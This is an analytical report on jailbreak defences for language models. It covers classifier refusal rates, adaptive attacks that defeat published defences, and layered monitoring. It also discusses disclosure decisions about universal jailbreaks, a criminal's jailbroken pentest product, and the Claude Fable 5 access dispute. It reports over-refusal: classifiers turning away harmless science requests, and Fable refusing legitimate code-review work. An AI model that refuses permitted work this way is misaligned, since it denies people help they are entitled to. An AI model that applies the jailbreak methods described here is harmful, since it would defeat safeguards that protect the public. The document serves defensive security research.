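### The cost of refusals

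Suppose that a service receives a million harmless requests. At the rate of the 2025 version, 0.38 extra refusals per hundred, the classifiers would turn away

1,000,000 × 0.0038 = 3,800

requests that the target would otherwise have answered. At 0.05%, the final 2026 system would turn away 500. The prototype's 44% would mean about 440,000.

The figure of 3,800 is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which an increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 refusals. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. The 2026 rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

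Anthropic describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic as an 87% drop. But the rebuilt 2025 design in the table refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses about a third less than that, though more than either intermediate system. Some of the 87% drop must therefore come from changes other than the new architecture, such as different training data, topics or thresholds.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. In 2025 the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and in 2026 the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Someone drafting a letter would never notice the classifiers, but most of the 500 people turned away may well be students, teachers and researchers in the fields the classifiers cover.

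### Testing against attackers who adapt

The 240-fold reduction in the rapid-response experiment and the 4.4% attack success rate against the 2025 classifiers both come from attacks that the researchers prepared in advance. A real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much this matters by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

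The researchers chose the method most likely to work against each defence and adapted it. Some methods used reinforcement learning, and others used a search in which a language model proposed changes to earlier attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring.

Three kinds of defence in the study are especially relevant here:

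- Two defences relied on extra wording in the prompt. Success rates rose from as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. The reminder that Hagendorff and colleagues added to every message needs the same kind of test.
- One model had been through training on a fixed collection of prompt injections. Its developers had reported a success rate of 2%, and the adaptive attack reached 96%. The researchers note that adversarial training has worked in the past only when new attacks are generated during training, as in OpenAI's self-play with GPT-Red.
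- Four defences were separate filters. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

The results for filters don't carry over directly to Anthropic's classifiers, which the team did not test. At least three of the four filters were small models, and the automated attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, a score that a commercial service would normally keep private. The team also allowed large computing budgets because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

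Even so, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports breaking some of the strongest classifier defences in deployment, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

At best, an adaptive test shows that capable people tried to break a defence and failed. It can't prove that the defence is secure, and the strength of the evidence depends on how hard they tried. Where the study directly compared automated search with human participants, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defence works. Anthropic did this in its first reward programme, so the 3,000 hours of testing on the prototype are better evidence of robustness than the 4.4% result on synthetic prompts, even though the 4.4% looks more precise.

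### Layers that fail on different attacks

A second layer helps only as far as it stops attacks that the first one misses. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters didn't stop their adaptive attacks.

Anthropic's probe is an example of a more useful second layer. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier human testing, its scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and used less compute. The team tuned the weights on the same exchanges it used for the comparison, but equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning probably doesn't explain the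 advantage.

Two classifiers trained on jailbreaks written by the same model may miss the same attacks, even if their architectures differ. A developer could reduce that risk by using several attacker models. Kritz and colleagues found more failures with two attackers than with one.

### Retraining and monitoring

A layered defence will still fail occasionally, and Sharma and colleagues recommend rapid response for when it does. A constitution provides broad coverage before release, and proliferation can then turn a jailbreak that gets through into new training data. In the February demonstration, the complete successes came only in the last two days. Regular updates would have forced participants to recheck what they had learned, though an attacker with a new strategy would still have had a head start.

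Monitoring can also interrupt a long search for a jailbreak, as it could with the J2 attackers. The exchange classifier covers only a single conversation. The AI Security Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a defence that judges each one separately lets an attacker start over indefinitely. Anthropic likewise suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

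Repeated flags are much better evidence of jailbreaking than a single one. Suppose an ordinary user sends 100 harmless requests and the classifier wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.05%. The chance of at least one flag is about 5%, so suspending everyone with a single flag would punish many innocent people. The chance of three or more is about 1 in 50,000. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace of that test. An account that made so many attempts would probably collect far more than three flags.

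However, false alarms are not really independent. A toxicologist who triggers the classifier once is likely to do so again the next day, and would soon look like an attacker in the records. Account monitoring therefore works better when it prompts a person to review the conversations than when it triggers an automatic ban. The reviewer can then add the false alarms to the list of allowed content, which the helpful-only model can use to write new harmless examples for the next round of training.

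## What was published, what was withheld and who gets access

Developers can retrain a classifier only on jailbreaks they know about. They learn of many from outside researchers, who have to decide how much of a working attack to publish.

### A research tool that became a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper had to make that decision about a jailbreak he hadn't set out to write. In August 2025 he was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, working on monitors to detect an AI agent covertly misbehaving. The monitors needed realistic training data, so he built a pipeline to produce transcripts of such behaviour. One model wrote a transcript, another judged how realistic it was, and the feedback was used to revise it. He planned to publish the code.

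On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse the prompt he gave to the writing model. After two or three hours of small changes, he had a universal jailbreak, a template that would take any harmful request. In roughly three days he confirmed that it worked without adjustment on three of the four frontier models of the time.

He later tested the template on 23 models from seven providers, using the 179 requests in ClearHarm, the set on catastrophic risks that Panfilov and colleagues had also used. The success rate, meaning the share of requests that got a perfect score from the judge on a single attempt, was between 84% and 100% for the nine most vulnerable models. It was 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0% for three newer Claude models. The judge used the StrongREJECT scoring rules, which often pass answers that are detailed but wrong. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity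 organisation, read some of the biology answers and found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed but still contained extensive actionable detail.

Barton-Cooper adapted the prompt himself, so no model wrote a jailbreak here. But his pipeline resembles automated red teaming, where the tester also needs an instruction that gets a model to write something it would normally refuse. Publishing such an instruction may give readers most of a jailbreak.

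He withheld the template and published the success rates with a very general description of the techniques. Safety institutes and affected developers can ask for the full version. He reasoned that every technique in the template was already public, that the results would help developers and policymakers, and that most of the danger lay in the finished template. He also removed the template's six components one at a time to measure their importance, and published the results with the components identified only by number. Readers can learn that one component made no difference and that the importance of the others varied by model, but they can't rebuild the attack from these results.

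He was unsure about the decision. Attackers can use even a table of success rates to choose which models to try first. He advises other researchers who plan to release a tool that makes models misbehave to first ask how many changes would turn it into a jailbreak.

### What other groups released

Scale AI has both withheld and published jailbreak prompts. It described how its J2 attackers worked and released parts of their conversations, but kept private the prompts that made the models willing to attack. It argued that the method was simple, that similar techniques had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover it. These are good reasons to publish the method, but they are also consistent with keeping the prompts private, because copying a prompt doesn't take a dedicated team.

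In another Scale AI project, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues released 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations. Experienced red teamers had attacked four research defences built on a small Llama model, each spending up to 30 minutes on a request. They succeeded on 52% to 88% of 240 HarmBench requests, depending on the defence. Before the release, the team deleted all the models' answers and many of the conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Lawyers checked the rest against US export rules, and the team told the developers of the defences what it had found. It judged the added risk low because other collections of hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely.

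That argument is about how the dataset compares with other jailbreaks that people could copy, but the dataset can also supply examples to an attacker model. Li and colleagues suggest using it to train or evaluate models that write multi-turn attacks. Each conversation comes with a label for its main tactic and the red teamer's comments on the approach. The labels and comments are equally useful to a developer building an automated red teamer and to someone who intends harm.

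| Project | What others received | What outsiders can check | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper's template | Success rates and a general description | Little, unless they obtain the full version | A list of the more vulnerable models |
| Scale AI's J2 | The method and parts of conversations | Whether the approach works with their own prompts | The idea, but they must first make a model willing |
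| Scale AI's human jailbreaks (Li and colleagues) | 2,912 prompts without the models' answers | Whether the prompts work on the three open defences or on other models | Attacks to reuse, or to show to an attacker model |
| Transluce's test tasks | At least 47 of the 48 tasks, which another team reused | Whether a different attacker does better on the same tasks | Little from the tasks alone, which are requests and not jailbreaks |
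| FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* | A redacted public report, with a full version for vetted readers | The broad ranking of models, if they build their own attacks | General types of technique and the models they work on |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red | A paper and test results, but not the model | The training method on a smaller scale | A description of a method that is expensive to copy |

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-Red was the simplest. Releasing the model would save an attacker an enormous training run, whereas the paper describing it saves much less work. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that training such a model is "not a trivial thing". The team had worked on it for more than a year, and OpenAI is confident that it is stronger than any copy. However, withholding GPT-Red doesn't keep everything it discovers out of reach, because outsiders with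 far fewer resources independently found one of its most effective kinds of attack.

### Arguments for publishing

Publication lets other researchers check a claim. Because 12 defences were public, Nasr and colleagues could show that they were much weaker than reported. Nobody outside Scale AI can check J2's exact prompts in the same way, so it's hard to tell how much of the attackers' success came from unusually good wording.

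Researchers can answer this objection by giving the full material only to people they trust. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. These readers should be able to catch errors in a success rate. The arrangement works less well for newcomers, who may be unable to prove they are established. It also lets the group that made a claim choose who examines it.

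Publication also helps with defence. Peng and colleagues needed only one example to train a classifier against a family of attacks, and a public example reaches every developer at once. Researchers can instead send examples to developers privately, but a private report helps only if the developer accepts it and acts on it, and a jailbreak that works on many models requires many reports.

Another argument is that attackers would find the same jailbreak anyway. The tests behind *AI Security Leaderboard* support this for some models. In July 2026, FAR.AI took 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four flagship models. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas. FAR.AI found 63 universal combinations for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1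 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for combining and testing techniques. Someone starting from nothing would pay more, which is a reason to be more careful with the software than with the findings. Rediscovering jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is evidently cheap, but the test gives no evidence that it is cheap for Fable 5 or Sol. A jailbreak for either of those two models would be more valuable to an attacker, and publishing it would do more harm.

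A simple calculation shows how rediscovery and fixes affect the decision. Suppose that a researcher publishes a jailbreak today, that an attacker would otherwise have found it after r days, and that the developer fixes it after f days in either case. Publication then adds

min(r, f)

days during which attackers can use it. If r is 30 and f is 10, it adds ten days.

Publication may also speed up the fix. If a developer ignores private reports and takes 300 days to fix a jailbreak, an attacker who finds it after 30 days can use it for 270. If publicity forces a fix within ten days, the exposure falls to ten days. But anyone can copy a published jailbreak, so those ten days could do more harm than 270 days of use by a single group.

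### Arguments for withholding

Reusing a finished prompt takes almost no skill. Barton-Cooper's template accepted any request, and the prompts behind J2 opened several models to misuse. But exact copies may soon stop working. FAR.AI expected public prompts to do worse when copied word for word, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so it wrote new versions using the same techniques. Publishing an exact prompt is therefore less dangerous after a fix, but the fix may not protect against variations.

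Developers can be slow to fix reported jailbreaks, or never fix them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which develops Grok (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). He included screenshots and redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Grok models later resisted his template much better, but he couldn't establish whether his report had contributed.

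This experience can support either publishing or withholding a jailbreak. If the developer isn't going to fix it, publishing it exposes the public for longer. But withholding it removes pressure that might have led to a fix. A researcher can often avoid this dilemma by publishing the success rate and the developer's response without the prompt, which embarrasses the developer and gives attackers much less to use.

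The case for withholding jailbreak prompts seems strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall downloaded copies, and a jailbreak could work on a copy for as long as anyone keeps it. But a technically skilled attacker who has the weights can also train the refusals away, so a prompt gives them little they couldn't already get. It gives more to people who use the model through a hosting service or have never trained a model. A host can add a classifier to block jailbreaks, but nobody can impose one on a private copy.

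The arguments for publishing success rates and general methods are therefore better than those for publishing ready-made prompts. The fact that others can rediscover a method is a good reason not to keep it secret, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have the finished prompts.

### Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

In computer security, a researcher usually reports a vulnerability privately, gives the developer a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no comparable system for most jailbreaks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report them. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they had.

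OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they can't see the standard the company uses to grade their results. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who signs may warn another developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

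Anthropic is much more open about jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government restricted Fable 5, not to a difference in risk. Another possible reason is that people can repair a vulnerable program, whereas biological information stays dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed. That could justify keeping harmful answers secret indefinitely, but not concealing that a jailbreak existed.

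Google objects instead that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution, because problems of this kind require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. The results of Peng and colleagues support this, though only for attacks of a kind already seen. Google may be right that no single report will solve the underlying problem, but it could still use the reports to stop known attacks.

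Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to warn governments and other affected companies. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer, and coordinate publication. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI systems into the centre's existing process.

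The comparison with software is limited because an update can remove a particular bug, but a jailbreak technique may work again after a small change. Publishing a jailbreak after the waiting period is therefore riskier than publishing a software bug. A central store of working jailbreaks would also be very attractive to thieves. Both authors find jailbreaks or run organisations that do, so they know the problem first-hand and would benefit from the changes they propose. But none of this justifies a company having no proper channel for reports.

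### Documented misuse

At least one criminal has advertised a commercial tool built on jailbroken models. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports findings from Cato CTRL, the research unit of security company Cato Networks. On 31 March 2026, a Russian-speaking cybercriminal who uses the name Trim posted a guide to bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards. By 21 June, Trim was marketing a product that scans websites for vulnerabilities and writes reports on how to exploit them. It combines Claude Opus 4.8, a second language model and 14 conventional scanning tools, with the jailbreaks built in.

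It is unknown whether a model wrote any of these jailbreaks. Mascellino says Trim documents the techniques but doesn't say how Trim developed them. Much of what is known about the product comes from Trim's own advertising, including the claim that a scan takes less than ten minutes. There is no count of victims. The conventional tools could account for a good part of what the product does.

Trim also claimed that one of the product's prompts drew on a leaked system prompt from Fable 5. Cato argues that knowing the exact wording of a system prompt helps an attacker get around each rule in it. If so, keeping the prompt secret gives a provider some protection, but only until the prompt leaks.

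Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention two other cases. The terrorist group Boko Haram has reportedly taught members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their operations. They don't attribute the jailbreaks in either case to an attacker model. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attackers don't use models to write jailbreaks, because a jailbreak's wording may not show whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts the attacker model would have the best chance of finding out, since it could see both the request for a jailbreak and the result.

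### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Withholding a prompt has little effect if people can ask a general-purpose model for another one, so developers and governments have to decide who may use capable models. The most prominent dispute over access, in June 2026, was about finding software vulnerabilities, but writing jailbreaks presents the same problem because attackers and defenders often make the same request.

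Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, within days of the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware, the order included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

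In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic officials object that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was out of proportion. She told Willison that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

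Anthropic's point about other models resembles the argument from rediscovery. Removing one product achieves little if users can switch to another with the same ability. But any developer could say this about its own model, and if governments always accepted it, they could never restrict an ability that more than one company offered. The argument is much stronger when the other model is already public and nobody can withdraw it.

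Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not cover other techniques. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the restrictions. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations with government approval. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

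Anthropic concluded that the industry needs a consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Fortune (2026) reports that the company began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scoring system, and promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The group has since published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. An agreed scale could help people distinguish a narrow jailbreak from one that defeats most of a model's safeguards, though it won't settle whether a model should be public.

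### Refusals and rules on testing

A developer could release a capable model and train it to refuse to write attacks, but the Fable 5 dispute shows that this training can also hinder defenders. Moussouris told Willison that the contested work involved IT experts who wanted help finding and patching bugs. Fable refused their plain request to review deliberately insecure code for security problems.

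Rules for professional testing usually depend on permission. In *Red teaming*, a page in its developer documentation, OpenAI tells customers of its testing service to submit only code and other assets that they own or are expressly authorised to test. They need OpenAI's written permission to analyse anyone else's code. On the same page, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates attacks on an AI application and helps developers examine the results. OpenAI therefore doesn't treat writing attacks as forbidden in itself.

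Such a rule is easier to apply to a customer than to a single prompt. A company can ask a customer for proof of authority and cancel the service if the proof is false. A model that receives a request for a jailbreak usually can't verify the requester's authority, and attackers can claim to have it too.

Attackers whom a commercial model refuses can still use published automated attacks. Li and colleagues ran six of these, including PAIR and a zero-shot method from DeepMind's 2022 work, with the default settings supplied by HarmBench. The attacks did much worse than human red teamers against the defences in that study, so they are no substitute for a strong attacker model, but they give anyone a starting point.

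Independent testers can break a provider's usage policy just by looking for harmful answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the legal protections companies offer to good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Testers may therefore need permission from the company whose weaknesses they want to expose.

### Monitoring and the price of an account

A provider can instead let a model help with testing and watch for misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives some evidence that this can work. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with account bans switched off. After several months of testing and fixes, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

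This is OpenAI's account of the institute's view, and it doesn't include the number of flags or how quickly a ban would have followed. The argument also depends on a ban being a serious setback. Trim claimed to have paid a reseller $4 for access to Claude. At that price, 50 replacements would cost $200, which is little for someone who plans to sell the result. A ban is more effective if the provider can recognise the same person on a new account, or if the attacker has to repeat part of the search each time.

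Monitoring also can't easily separate attackers from independent red teamers. Both send many harmful requests and vary them after each refusal, so they trigger the same flags. A provider could exempt researchers from bans if they register in advance, but it would have to vet them.

### Vetted access and official testers

A developer can remove some restrictions for people it has vetted. The UK AI Security Institute was exempt from bans, and OpenAI also gave it helpful-only models, prototypes of new safeguards, internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off individual layers of defence so that the institute could test the others separately.

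With this access, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, and the two teams spoke about once a week. OpenAI then used the institute's universal jailbreaks, some of them found with automated methods, to measure and improve its monitoring. Davies describes similar work with Anthropic in *State of Jailbreaks*.

CAISI tested a different product, ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It found two new software vulnerabilities that seemed harmless because of the product's other protections. When CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, the full sequence worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI found the vulnerabilities with help from ChatGPT Agent itself, which runs on a general-purpose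 model. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

Barton-Cooper, by contrast, never got a personal reply from SpaceXAI. The two cases involve different companies and kinds of vulnerability, and software bugs are generally easier to fix than jailbreaks. But an official tester also has a known contact and a developer that has agreed in advance to listen. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, says companies dispute the severity of its findings and don't guarantee they will act on them.

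Each vetted tester given access to a helpful-only model adds some chance of a leak, and that model is more useful to an attacker than the public version. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers, recording how testers use it, and ending their access when the work is finished. The arrangements with OpenAI were voluntary, so a developer could refuse access to a tester whose findings it disliked.

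Independent red teamers usually have access only to public models. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, they can remove the refusals from an open one, but it may be a weaker attacker and miss jailbreaks that a stronger one would find. If their test finds nothing, the result is less reassuring than the same result from an institute with a helpful-only frontier model. The disadvantage may be small where open models are nearly as good as closed ones, as Kimi K2.6 was in *Claudini*. Where the gap is larger, a developer could let independent testers use a helpful-only model on its servers to write attacks, but only against targets they have permission to test.
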